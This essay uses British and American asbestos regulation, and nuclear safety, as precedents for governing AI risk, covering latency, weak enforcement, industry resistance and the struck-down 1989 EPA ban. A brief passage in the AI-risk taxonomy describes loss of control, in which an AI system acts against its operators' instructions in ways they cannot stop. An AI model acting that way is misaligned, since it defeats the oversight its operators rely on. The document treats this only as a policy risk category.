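# Asbestos and nuclear safety as precedents for governing AI risk

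## What a past regulation can tell us about AI

Asbestos and ionising radiation entered industry and medicine in the late nineteenth century, and both can cause cancer decades after exposure. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case histories from the European Environment Agency, dates the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896 and the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898. Governments brought radiation under control comparatively early, but Britain did not ban asbestos until 1998, and the European Union did not until 1999. People now cite both histories in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), as precedents for how to regulate it.

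### Asbestos

Asbestos is a group of strong, heat-resistant mineral fibres that occur naturally. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the same collection, dates the start of large-scale supply to 1879, when mining of chrysotile, or white asbestos, began at Thetford in Canada. Within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than a hundred products from it. Asbestos worked well in boiler insulation, brake linings, fireproofing and cement roof tiles. According to one 1919 estimate, theatre fires killed 2,216 people during the 1870s and 1880s, and asbestos could have prevented 95 per cent of these deaths.

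Asbestos harms people mainly when they breathe in its dust. It causes asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that leaves people short of breath, and cancers of the lung, larynx and ovaries. It also causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that is nearly always fatal. Gee and Greenberg report that asbestosis and most of the lung cancers seem to need ten or more years of exposure, whereas a few months can be enough for mesothelioma. Latency, the time between exposure and disease, averages 20 to 25 years for lung cancer and about 40 for mesothelioma. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Asbestos* (2024) attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide to exposure at work, based on 2016 figures. More than 50 countries now prohibit the use of asbestos, but people there will keep dying from past exposure for many years.

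### Ionising radiation

Ionising radiation is energy that atoms release as particles or as electromagnetic waves, such as X-rays and gamma rays. Everyone receives some from rocks, air and space. Medicine accounts for 98 per cent of the dose that people get from human-made sources, according to WHO's *Ionizing radiation and health effects* (2023), and nuclear power accounts for part of the rest.

Grays measure the radiation dose that a tissue absorbs. Sieverts measure the potential for harm by adjusting that dose for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organ. A millisievert is a thousandth of a sievert.

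Radiation does two kinds of damage. It can kill cells, and when it kills enough of them, organs fail. It can also alter a cell that survives and may eventually grow into a cancer, as the CDC's *About Health Effects of Radiation* explains.

Radiation kills enough cells to cause harm only above a threshold dose. Acute radiation syndrome, with nausea, vomiting and a failing immune system, begins at about 1 sievert received in a short time, and 10 sieverts can kill within days or weeks. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compares 0.75 gray, delivered within minutes or hours, to 18,000 chest X-rays over the whole body. Keeping doses below the threshold prevents these injuries entirely.

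A larger dose of radiation makes cancer more likely but not more severe. *Health effects of ionising radiation*, from Australia's radiation regulator, ARPANSA, gives a working figure for the risk of fatal cancer of about 1 in 20,000 per millisievert when the dose builds up slowly. If 100,000 people each received one millisievert, that figure would predict five deaths, an increase nobody could measure. Epidemiologists have not been able to clearly establish effects below a few tens of millisieverts, so regulators use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero.

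A doctor also could not pick out the five patients, because no type of cancer is caused only by radiation. But asbestos causes most mesotheliomas, according to the National Cancer Institute's *What is asbestos?*, so a cluster of that rare disease points to asbestos as the cause.

### The risks from AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, with contributions from more than a hundred experts. It sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning broader harms to society (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*). It counts loss of control as a malfunction (IISD, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*).

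For arguments from precedent a slightly different division is more useful:

- Harm from systems in ordinary use arises when people employ a product roughly as its maker intended and somebody suffers anyway. The system gives misleading information, say, or its spread costs people their jobs.
- Deliberate misuse means that a person sets out to do harm and AI helps: with a fraud, a cyberattack, or a biological or chemical weapon.
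- Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' instructions in ways they cannot readily stop.

Asbestos is most relevant to the risks of ordinary AI use, since it harmed people as a legal and effective product. A reactor accident is more like losing control of an AI system, and the theft of bomb material is more like misuse. An argument that holds for one of these risks may not apply to another, and people who write about "AI risk" in general often do not say which they mean.

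### The instruments

Six instruments recur in the histories of asbestos and nuclear safety and in proposals for AI. The asbestos examples below come from Gee and Greenberg. The example of self-policing comes from Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), a study for the US research organisation RAND.

| Instrument | How it works | An instance |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure limit | The law sets a maximum for the amount of a hazardous agent that a worker or member of the public may receive | Britain, 1969: 2 million asbestos fibres per cubic metre of factory air |
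| Licensing | An activity may begin only after a regulator has accepted the operator's case that it is safe | Britain, 1984: licences for contractors who remove asbestos |
| Ban | The law forbids a product or activity, sometimes with exemptions | France, 1997: all asbestos, with temporary exemptions where no safer substitute existed |
| Inspection | Officials, or experts from other companies, visit a site and check what happens there | Britain, from 1931: factory inspectors and the first asbestos dust rules |
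| Liability | Whoever caused a harm has a legal duty to pay for it | Britain, 2000: £1.15 million for the family of a surgeon who died of mesothelioma at 47 |
| Industry self-policing | Companies or researchers make rules for themselves and keep to them without a legal duty | Biologists' voluntary halt to certain gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s |

Limits, licences and bans are meant to work before anyone falls ill. Liability applies afterwards, and it prevents harm only if companies expect to pay damages.

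The instruments also differ in how much knowledge they require. To set an exposure limit, a government must be able to measure the hazard and have some idea of how harm increases with exposure. The sievert makes this possible for radiation, but AI so far has no accepted equivalent. Licensing shifts the burden of proof from the government to the operator, who must show that the activity is safe. Liability requires a court to trace one person's injury to one cause, which is far easier for mesothelioma than for lung cancer in a smoker.

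Self-policing by scientists has worked in some cases and failed in others. Laboratories everywhere kept to a halt on gene splicing until scientists agreed on safeguards at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California. Scientists called for similar restraint in editing human embryos, but in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of gene-edited babies. Vermeer thinks the earlier halt held because a fairly small community agreed on the danger, and he saw no such agreement about AI when he wrote.

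### What a precedent can prove

People use precedents in three ways. The first is as a model to copy. Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, has suggested an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees the peaceful use of nuclear technology. The second is as a warning. People cite asbestos, for example, to show what happens if governments wait for proof. The third is to explain when rules arise, and so to forecast whether and when AI will get them.

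All three share a form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out. Two cases are alike in certain known respects, and the first has some further feature, so the second plausibly has it too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued this way that other planets might be inhabited, because like the Earth they orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and several have moons. These likenesses are real but support the conclusion very weakly. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse introduced terms that help explain why. She called the likenesses between two cases horizontal relations, and the links inside each case, such as causal ones, vertical relations. That Earth and Mars both have moons is a horizontal relation. It supports Reid's conclusion only if having a moon helps a planet to support life, which is a vertical relation.

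So the test for a precedent is whether the feature the two cases share explains the outcome in the earlier case. Differences matter too, because one of them could remove that cause in the later case. The scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May wanted government staff to routinely list likenesses and differences whenever somebody proposed an analogy, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes. Their reason, according to The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025), was that people who use an analogy commit themselves to definite claims about cause and effect, usually without noticing.

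Using a past regulation as a model requires explaining why it worked. Controls on nuclear weapons have slowed their spread, and according to Vermeer, governments concentrated on things they could watch and guard: fissile material, test explosions, and missiles. The end products of AI development are digital. They consist of code and model weights, the numbers a system learns in training. If nothing physical in AI can be controlled the way uranium is, nuclear regulation is a much less useful model. Computer chips are the obvious candidate, and the United States already restricts their export.

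The choice of precedent can also determine the lesson in advance. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, an essay that predates today's AI systems, draws on railways and the telegraph. Governments regulated railway rates and worker safety but not the tracks and switches, so the essay recommends regulating AI's effects rather than the technology. Someone who started from nuclear reactors, which a regulator must approve before they run, would recommend nearly the opposite. Neither recommendation is worth much without an explanation of why that kind of rule suited that kind of hazard.

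Using a past regulatory failure as a warning about AI requires identifying what caused the failure and arguing that AI shares that cause. Explaining when rules arise takes more than one case, because a single case cannot separate the conditions that mattered from those that happened to be present. How the cases were chosen also matters. The *Introduction* to the European Environment Agency's collection concedes that all fourteen of its histories concern something that governments wrongly took to be harmless. The editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but found none they considered strong enough. The collection can therefore show how warnings come to have no effect, but not how often they turn out to be false, which someone deciding what to do about a new technology would also want to know.

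### A worked example

Britain did not ban asbestos until a century after the first warning about it. Unless the causes of that delay also apply to AI, it doesn't follow that AI will be regulated late too.

Gee and Greenberg name several causes, but they most stress what they call the "latency lacuna". When a factory reduces its dust, its owners can say that past conditions were bad and present ones are safe. Nobody can refute them, because no worker has yet spent the 20 years in the cleaner air that it would take to see its effects. By the time those effects are known, the factory is cleaner still, and the owners can repeat the claim. A doctor made a similar claim to a British inquiry in 1906, and others repeated it for decades.

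Enforcement was also weak, with only two prosecutions under the 1931 rules in 37 years. Companies resisted evidence of harm. When the epidemiologist Richard Doll found ten times the expected risk of lung cancer among long-serving workers at Turner Brothers, a British manufacturer, the company's directors tried to suppress the result. Because the costs fell on other people, chiefly sick workers, their families and the health service, asbestos stayed cheap and the search for substitutes slowed.

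The order of importance is a matter of judgement. In its preface to the collection, the European Environment Agency suspects that a lack of political will did more to delay action than a lack of information. Most of the contributors also took part in the histories they tell, as the editors acknowledge, and Greenberg had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases.

Deliberate misuse of AI has almost no latency, since the victims of a cyberattack tend to find out within days or months. A hazard that acts fast can get a fast response even while experts disagree about it. In London in 1854, the physician John Snow blamed a cholera outbreak on a street pump, against majority medical opinion, and the authorities removed its handle the next day. A sudden loss of control over AI would probably be closer to cholera than to asbestos in this respect, provided that people survived it and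 could still respond.

Harm from ordinary use of AI looks more like harm from asbestos, because effects on employment or on people's capacity to decide for themselves could build up over years. The resulting gap in evidence depends on how fast the product changes as well as how slowly the harm appears. If developers replace a model within months, a careful two-year study describes a model no longer on sale, and its developer can reply that the new version is better. Even a short delay before harm appears may then be enough to keep the evidence permanently out of date.

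As with asbestos, an AI developer can earn the revenue from a system while third parties bear part of the damage, whatever kind of damage it is. Governments and companies can still influence whether enforcement and candour will be as poor as they were with asbestos, so forecasters cannot assume they will be.

Long latency alone cannot explain the century of delay in acting on asbestos. Cancers caused by radiation also take years or decades to appear, yet governments acted on radiation much sooner. One difference is that a large dose of radiation also visibly burns the skin within days or weeks, while asbestos dust gives no such early sign.

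## Asbestos in Britain: a century from first warning to ban

The first warnings about asbestos in Britain came from inspectors who visited the factories, because the dust gives no early sign of harm. Lucy Deane, one of the first women to work as a government factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring the people who breathed it. Thomas Legge, a medical inspector, had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles like glass. Women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910.

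Gee and Greenberg write that nobody refuted these reports or acted on them. The reports were easy to miss. In *Too little, too late?*, the historian Peter Bartrip (1998) points out that asbestos was only one of four dusty trades that the inspectors singled out in 1898. It took up less than six lines of the next year's 536-page report.

In 1899 Montague Murray, a doctor at Charing Cross Hospital in London, saw a man of 33 with scarred lungs. The man had worked with asbestos for fourteen years, ten of them in a carding room, where machines comb out the fibres before spinning. He told Murray that he was the only survivor of the ten people working in the room when he started, and that the others had died at about thirty. Murray described the case in 1906 to a government inquiry into compensation for industrial diseases. He added that he had heard factories now took considerable trouble to keep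 workers from inhaling the dust. The inquiry left asbestos disease off its list for compensation. Nobody traced the dead colleagues or examined the people still working at the factory.

Officials looked again in 1910–11, when the Factory Department, the inspectors' head office, surveyed the industry and found no serious hazard. In 1912 it had guinea pigs breathe the dust, and their lungs showed mild scarring. A further inquiry in 1917 found nothing new. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers because they assumed the work was harmful.

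Then individual cases began to accumulate. Nellie Kershaw, who had worked in the spinning room at Turner Brothers in Rochdale, died in 1924, and the pathologist William Cooke blamed asbestos particles in her lungs. But she also had tuberculosis, which scars the lungs too. In February 1928 a Glasgow hospital was treating an asbestos worker whose doctors could rule out infection and all other industrial dusts as the cause. The Factory Department opened an inquiry the next month.

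### The study of 1930

Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, and Charles Price, an engineering inspector, estimated in *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs* (1930) that about 2,200 people in Britain breathed pure or nearly pure asbestos dust at work. Price studied the machinery, and Merewether examined 374 of the workers. Merewether excluded eleven whose earlier jobs, such as quarrying or coal mining, might have scarred their lungs, which left 363. He took a full work history from each person, examined every chest and had 133 people X-rayed.

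He found definite asbestosis in 95 of the 363, or 26 per cent, and early signs of it in another 21. The rate rose steeply with length of service.

| Years in the industry | Workers examined | With definite asbestosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 (26%) |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 (32%) |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 (54%) |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 (81%) |

Gee and Greenberg give 66 per cent for the longest-serving group. That looks like a mistake, since 65.9 per cent is the 1930 report's figure for workers aged 40 to 49. Tweedale and Hansen's *Protecting the Workers* (1998) also puts the rate after twenty years at four in five.

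The overall figure of 26 per cent has two opposing biases. Merewether deliberately picked long-serving workers because they were scarce. In one count of 775 people, 483 had been in the industry for less than five years. Correcting for this, he put the rate across these parts of the industry at a little under one in eight. But all except one of the people he examined were at work on the day, so he missed those whom the disease had already forced out of the factory. He heard of several such people who were ill at home or in sanatoria. The true rate was therefore higher than one in eight, but nobody measured how much higher.

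The study also linked the disease to the amount of dust. Spinning was less dusty than carding or weaving, and spinners took about fifteen years to reach roughly the rate of asbestosis that people in dustier jobs reached after five. Merewether concluded that workers could get through a normal working life without the full disease only if dust fell below the level these spinners had been exposed to. He was optimistic that this was possible and expected a great reduction in asbestosis within about a decade.

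### What the 1931 rules covered

Employers had a legal right to object to safety rules, so in practice the Home Office, then the ministry in charge of factory safety, negotiated until everyone agreed. A committee of two inspectors and three company representatives spent the second half of 1930 working out how to ventilate each process. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, saw the resulting plan in April 1931. Its medical adviser, Legge, who had left the inspectorate in protest when the government refused to ban lead paint, welcomed the plan.

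The measures that followed were the first of their kind in the world. Employers had to ventilate the dustiest processes or supply breathing apparatus. Workers disabled by asbestosis could claim compensation, as could the families of workers it killed. A Medical Board of government-appointed doctors would examine workers regularly and suspend those no longer fit for the job.

The dust rules exempted work on board ships and jobs with only occasional exposure. The medical scheme was narrower still, covering only "scheduled areas", the departments that did crushing, carding, spinning, weaving and mattress-making. At Turner Brothers in Rochdale, only about half the workforce worked in these areas. The scheme also left out laggers, who wrap pipes and boilers in insulation. Workers who had left the industry before May 1931 could not claim compensation, and those who left later had to claim within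 three years, although asbestosis typically takes fifteen years or more to appear.

The rules also set a lenient threshold for dust. The committee took conditions in spinning rooms as its "dust datum" and required action only where a process was dustier. Merewether had found asbestosis among spinners and had asked for less dust than they had breathed. The committee specified spinning "under good general conditions", which may have been cleaner than the rooms he had in mind. But the datum was a comparison with another process, which inspectors could not measure with an instrument.

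Within a year Merewether found that packers, warehousemen and storekeepers were also at risk, and he recommended including them in the scheme. According to Tweedale and Hansen, who worked from company papers that came to light through a later lawsuit, the manufacturers met in June 1932 to arrange "an organised line of resistance". They then promised officials that they would interpret the scheme broadly, and the Home Office dropped the proposal.

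The Medical Board was also a disappointment. It X-rayed only about one worker in ten at its routine examinations in the 1930s, and it suspended people only when it considered further work dangerous for them. By 1940 it had suspended 139 workers for asbestosis across the industry, while 148 people died of the disease between 1931 and 1940, according to official figures. The Board gave Florence Fairbourn, a weaver in Leeds, a dozen certificates saying that no action was necessary. She died in 1946, aged 36, and the coroner gave heart disease and asbestosis as the causes.

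There were only two prosecutions under the dust rules in 37 years, and the penalties were trivial, so firms risked little by not paying for better ventilation. So few prosecutions could also mean that most firms obeyed, and Merewether praised the industry's efforts in 1942. But in the 1970s the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, examined how the rules were enforced at one Yorkshire factory, and his report was very critical of the inspectors.

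### Were the rules reasonable for their time?

Historians disagree about how harshly to judge the officials. Bartrip argues that later writers have blamed them for not knowing what nobody yet knew. Before the mid-1920s, he says, there was no compelling medical evidence and nobody was campaigning for rules. Even in 1929, standard works on lung disease did not mention asbestos. The Glasgow case, a single patient, removed the doubt, and officials issued national regulations less than four years later. Neither the unions nor Legge accused them of delay.

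Greenberg and the legal scholar Nick Wikeley replied to Bartrip under the same title, *Too little, too late?* (1999). By Bartrip's account, they argued that officials had ample warning before 1928 and settled the rules mainly with the manufacturers, that Turner & Newall (the parent company of Turner Brothers) tried throughout to limit regulation, and that the official death figures were too low. In *Rejoinder*, Bartrip conceded that in hindsight the rules covered too few people and allowed too much dust, but he maintained that the regulators had acted promptly and conscientiously on what they knew.

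Bartrip has the better case on speed, at least from 1928. His defence of the rules' scope is weaker, because people pointed out some of the gaps at the time. By his own account, the TUC asked in July 1931 for compulsory ventilation in ship repair and for rules that covered spinning, and officials refused both. Merewether's warning about packers came a year later. Legge himself, in a book published after his death in 1932, wrote that opportunities to discover and prevent the disease "were badly missed".

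Bartrip also offers evidence that the rules worked. Inspectors recorded 18 deaths from asbestosis in 1957, twice as many as in 1931, although Britain was importing more than seven times as much asbestos. But most of the people who died in 1957 had inhaled the dust in 1942 or earlier, so the comparison uses deaths and imports from different periods. The count was also incomplete. Tweedale and Hansen found at least thirty Turner & Newall workers whose post-mortems revealed asbestosis after the Medical Board had passed them as fit or diagnosed something else. The rules probably did make the dustiest rooms less deadly, but these figures are not enough to measure by how much.

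### Cancer changes the problem

The 1931 rules dealt with asbestosis, which seemed to need years of heavy exposure. Reports of lung cancer in asbestos workers appeared from the 1930s, and Germany made it a compensable disease in 1943. In Britain, Turner Brothers asked Richard Doll to study its Rochdale workers in 1953. In 1955 he published his finding that they had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer, which the company's directors had tried to suppress. Britain did not compensate workers with the cancer for another thirty years, and then only if they also had asbestosis. Smoking was part of the reason, because as more people smoked, it became harder to blame any one case on asbestos. According to a later study, asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five, smoking alone by ten, and the two together by more than fifty.

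Mesothelioma was easier to trace to asbestos because it is so rare. In 1955 a South African doctor, Sleggs, noticed several cases near asbestos mines and sent some to the pathologist J. C. Wagner. They toured the district, asking colleagues and relatives of the dead where each victim had worked and lived. In 1960 they reported earlier contact with asbestos in 45 of 47 cases. Some victims had never worked in the industry but had played on waste dumps as children.

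Newhouse and Thompson (1965) found similar cases in London. They reviewed 76 mesothelioma cases in one hospital's records and found that more than half the patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did. Of the rest, a third had lived within half a mile of a factory owned by the Cape company.

These findings undermined the assumption behind the 1931 rules that the danger lay in the dustiest rooms of the factory. Meanwhile, far more people were handling asbestos. British imports grew from 24,000 tonnes in 1930 to 187,000 in 1964, according to Willoughby's *Weighing up our past mistakes in regulating asbestos*, and much of this went into buildings. A claimant named McDonald learned in 2012 that he had mesothelioma and blamed it on dust he had been exposed to on visits to a power station decades earlier. According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment, the trial judge found that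 his exposure had been no higher than levels that people in the 1950s and 1960s thought unlikely to be a real risk.

### How the danger stayed unproven

Gee and Greenberg identify several recurring errors of reasoning, including treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of no harm. Finding no harm is reassuring only if the search would have detected any that existed. The 1906 inquiry accepted hearsay that conditions had improved, and nobody checked it. Turner Brothers' own investigations in Rochdale found no sign of lung cancer, but the company doctor who ran them admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil".

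Another error was to treat healthy old workers as evidence that the work was safe. Deane warned in 1898 that every unhealthy trade has a few veterans who seem to thrive on it, and that only proper statistics of death and illness could show what had happened to the others. Merewether's table includes four such veterans, who had twenty years' service or more and no definite asbestosis. Yet in 1952 the Turner Brothers doctor came back from the Canadian mines reassured because many men over seventy still worked there. Gee met the same argument in the 1980s, when he visited factories as a union safety adviser and workers told him about the fit pensioners at the annual party, where nobody could see how many others had died.

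The latency lacuna was harder to avoid, because it could mislead even a careful statistician. The table below adds the average latency, which is 20 to 25 years for lung cancer and about 40 for mesothelioma, to the dates of three stages in dust control.

| Dust conditions | Lung cancers appear | Mesotheliomas appear | Next change in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation rules fully in force, 1933 | 1953–58 | about 1973 | New exposure limit, 1969 |
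| Limit of 2 million fibres per cubic metre, 1969 | 1989–94 | about 2009 | Lower limits, 1984 |
| Limits of 0.5 million (white) and 0.2 million (brown), 1984 | 2004–09 | about 2024 | Ban on blue and brown asbestos, 1985 |

The tenfold risk was in people with at least twenty years' exposure. When Doll published in 1955, workers who had started under the new ventilation in 1933 had at most 22 years' exposure, so the figure mostly reflected the older, dustier conditions. Doll thought the risk was falling as fewer workers had spent long in those conditions.

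In 1964 a follow-up study of the same factory suggested that the hazards to life might "have been completely eliminated". The worker first exposed in 1933 was then 31 years past that exposure, nine years short of the average time to mesothelioma. In 1969 the government tightened the rules, but nobody could tell whether the new limit was safe until disease had had time to develop in workers first exposed under it. The limit had been out of force for at least five years by the time the first lung cancers in those workers would be expected.

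In the first row of the table, lung cancers caused by the 1933 conditions should have appeared by 1958, eleven years before the next rules. But few workers had spent all those years in the cleaner air, and smoking obscured the result.

Researchers could get around the problem in two ways. They could study the people with the heaviest current exposure, as Irving Selikoff did with American insulation workers, or estimate the effect of low doses from the known effect of higher ones. The second method let the epidemiologist Julian Peto tell a government inquiry in the late 1970s, rather than in 1989, that about one worker in ten would develop asbestosis at the 1969 limit.

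### Television and the rules of 1984

The 1931 rules came out of an official inquiry, with little public involvement. From the mid-1960s, newspapers and television kept public attention on asbestos. ITV's *World in Action* in 1971 and the BBC's *Horizon* in 1975 reported on Acre Mill, a Cape factory in Yorkshire. Max Madden, a local MP, formally complained that inspectors had not enforced the 1931 rules there, which led to the Ombudsman's critical report. The government responded in 1976 by appointing an inquiry, the Simpson Committee.

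The committee reported in 1979. It recommended bans on blue asbestos, which the industry had already withdrawn, and on spraying asbestos as insulation, which had almost died out. Its other proposals, which would have cost money, were to license contractors who removed asbestos and to halve the exposure limit for white asbestos to 1 million fibres per cubic metre.

In 1982 Yorkshire Television broadcast a two-hour documentary, *Alice, a Fight for Life*, at peak viewing time. Alice Jefferson was 47 and had mesothelioma after working at Acre Mill for a few months. Doll was among those who called the film unscientific and emotional. The government responded by carrying out the committee's recommendations. In 1984 it brought in the licences and set limits well below those the committee had proposed, at 0.5 million fibres for white asbestos and 0.2 million for brown.

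The committee had finished its work three years before the film, so the government already had its advice, and the broadcast made it harder to defend not acting on it. Gee and Greenberg say that the impact was immediate, and the timing supports them, though Gee was campaigning on the unions' side in those years. MPs, some unions and Nancy Tait also kept up the pressure. Tait, a widow, helped reveal that Turner Brothers was still paying some workers' widows £1 a week, on terms hardly changed since the 1930s.

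### The ban, and what an earlier one would have saved

Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and tightened its rules again in 1987 and 1989. White asbestos remained legal until the full ban, which the government adopted in 1998 and put into force the next year. By then imports had already fallen by 99 per cent, from 190,000 tonnes in 1973 to 1,840 in 1998, according to Bartrip. The European Union adopted its own ban in 1999 and gave member states until 2005 to apply it.

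France had banned asbestos in 1997, and Canada, a major producer, challenged the French and European bans at the World Trade Organization (WTO) as barriers to trade. A WTO panel ruled against Canada in September 2000, and the Appellate Body upheld the ban in 2001. It accepted that all types of asbestos cause cancer and that there was no known safe level of exposure. The judges found that nobody had demonstrated Canada's claim that controlled use would protect workers well enough. They also held that a country need not quantify a risk before acting on it, and that it may rely on a respected minority of scientists. The ruling, which came more than a century after Deane's report, made it easier for governments to ban a hazard before the evidence was complete.

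By Willoughby's count, asbestos diseases still kill more than 5,000 people a year in Britain. Gee and Greenberg give no estimate of how many an earlier British ban would have saved, but they cite one for the Netherlands, which banned asbestos in 1993. The Dutch health ministry expected 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030, at a cost of 67 billion guilders. According to a 1999 study for Greenpeace Netherlands, a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 of them and saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. The remaining third would have fallen ill anyway, many from dust they had already inhaled. The study used 1965 because most experts had by then accepted that asbestos causes mesothelioma, so the estimate does not depend on unusual foresight.

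Greenpeace was campaigning on the issue, and the figures include what a ban would have saved but don't subtract what it would have cost. R. L. Maynard made a similar complaint when he reviewed the whole European Environment Agency collection, which he thought avoided the hard cases where no good substitute exists. In 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* called a total ban "ludicrous", arguing, with little evidence, that asbestos was often irreplaceable and could save more lives than it endangered. Substitutes for most uses were available by the 1970s, and many American oil refineries had used mineral wool for insulation since the 1940s and 1950s.

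## Asbestos in the United States: a ban made, struck down and made again

Much of the strongest American evidence about asbestos came from people who installed it. In 1964 Irving Selikoff, a doctor at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, published a study of insulation workers, a trade that Britain's 1931 medical scheme had left out. Insulators moved from one contractor to the next, so no employer could list everyone who had done the work. Selikoff instead used their union's records, which showed when members had joined and which of them had died, so his study was not limited to workers still fit enough to turn up.

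Selikoff found asbestosis in 339 of 392 workers with long exposure (86 per cent). Merewether had found a similar rate among his longest-serving factory workers, but there were only 21 of them. Selikoff also found raised rates of mesothelioma and of cancers of the lung, stomach, colon and rectum. According to Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.*, industry representatives at a New York conference that year agreed that only an end to exposure would prevent the cancers.

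The federal government began by limiting exposure at work. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set a limit of 12 fibres per cubic centimetre of air, six times the British limit of 1969. It cut the limit to 5 in 1972, 2 in 1976 and 0.2 in 1986. Julian Peto expected about one in ten workers to develop asbestosis at the limit of 2, which was in force for ten years. By 1991, according to Judge Smith's opinion in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, OSHA was considering a limit of 0.1, which it adopted in 1994. OSHA could regulate only workplaces, but asbestos products also shed fibres in homes and on roads as they wore out.

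### A law that put the burden on the regulator

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave EPA, the federal environmental agency, power to regulate chemicals from manufacture to disposal. EPA had to review a new chemical before a company could sell it, but tens of thousands of chemicals already on the market, including asbestos, could stay there untested (Rothschild 2023, *Unreasonable Risk*). To restrict one of these, EPA had to find that it posed an "unreasonable risk" and then choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. The act listed the options, from a total ban down to warning labels, record-keeping and notices to buyers. If a company sued, EPA had to support its rule with "substantial evidence" in the rulemaking record, a stricter test than courts normally apply to such rules.

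EPA made asbestos its test case because the dangers were well known. It announced in 1979 that it intended to regulate asbestos, and it issued the rule in 1989. Rothschild, who worked from the agency's archives, attributes nearly seven of those ten years to politics and procedure rather than science. EPA first tried to reach a voluntary agreement with the industry. When it sent draft rules to the White House budget office in 1984, a manufacturers' association and the Canadian embassy lobbied against them. Budget officials then insisted that EPA leave asbestos to OSHA, and in early 1985 EPA's political appointees agreed. After members of Congress objected, EPA returned to its own plan and proposed a ban in 1986. Hearings, nine days of cross-examination and revisions took almost three more years.

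The final rule banned most asbestos products in three stages, in 1990, 1993 and 1996. It exempted a few uses with no good substitute, such as rocket engines. EPA estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 with future benefits discounted, at a cost of $450–800 million.

### Why the judges struck it down

Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 three judges of the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit unanimously threw out the rule. They accepted that asbestos was dangerous, and upheld EPA's decisions to treat all types of fibre alike and to deal with the whole life of a product rather than leave the problem to OSHA. Their main objection was that EPA had compared a ban only with no further regulation. Judge Smith read "least burdensome" to mean that the agency must start with the mildest option, work out its costs and benefits, and consider a stricter one only if the milder one would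 not reduce the risk enough. EPA had not calculated how many lives labels or stricter workplace controls would save. It thought this unnecessary because no level of exposure was free of risk, but Smith replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk.

The judges also found the ban too expensive for several products. The table gives EPA's estimates as they appear in the opinion, along with the cost per life saved.

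| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost ($ million) | Cost per life ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | 207–263 | 6–8 |
| Coatings | 3.33 | 46–181 | 14–54 |
| Pipe | 3 | 128–227 | 43–76 |
| Paper products | 0.60 | 4–5 | 7–8 |
| Shingles | 0.32 | 23–34 | 72–106 |
| Whole rule | 148 or 202 | 450–800 | 2.2–5.4 |

The opinion gives no separate cost for brakes and similar products, which accounted for more than 102 of the 148 lives the rule would save. Subtracting the cost of the five products in the table from the total leaves roughly $40–90 million for brakes and everything else, or less than $1 million per life. Those five products made up about nine-tenths of the cost and about a quarter of the benefit. *Scientific American* complains that the manufacturers falsely claimed the rule would save only three lives. That figure was EPA's own, but it applied to pipe alone.

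Smith called EPA's work on brakes its most impressive and wrote that the judges might have upheld the brake ban if the only disputes had been over cost and the cancer estimates. But engineers commissioned by EPA had warned that replacement brakes without asbestos might not be safe in older cars designed for asbestos. EPA had not estimated how many people might die in the resulting crashes. It had also declined to weigh the cancer risk from substitutes. The ban on asbestos pipe would save about three lives in thirteen years, but EPA had separately estimated that vinyl chloride from factories making plastic pipe, the likely replacement, could cause as many as twenty deaths a year.

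EPA also made a procedural error by adding exposure estimates after the hearings closed, so the companies never had a chance to question them. These estimates, borrowed from similar kinds of work, accounted for almost 80 per cent of the expected benefit of banning asbestos gaskets.

### How to count a death forty years away

Because of latency, the value of an asbestos ban depends heavily on how much weight an agency gives to future benefits. Economists usually discount later costs and benefits, giving a benefit *t* years away the weight 1/(1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the yearly discount rate. At 3 per cent, a rate EPA used, a death prevented in 40 years counts as 0.31 of a death prevented today.

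EPA discounted benefits from the time when a worker would have inhaled the dust. Smith held that it should discount them from the time of the injury. At average latencies, that change would reduce the benefit by more than two-thirds for mesothelioma and by about half for lung cancer. Smith also defended discounting lives at all, which some people object to, by arguing that an agency that discounts costs but not lives is no longer comparing them on the same basis.

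Smith also thought EPA had counted benefits over too short a period. Its estimates stopped in 2000, and it listed every life saved after that as an "unquantified benefit". But a worker who started at 20 would still be at risk more than thirty years after the estimates ended. EPA argued that these later lives justified even the bans that looked too expensive. Smith allowed that unquantified benefits could settle a close case, but he refused to let EPA choose a short period and then rely on everything it had left out. Counting more years would have raised the estimated benefit and discounting from the time of injury would have lowered it, but Smith did not calculate the combined effect.

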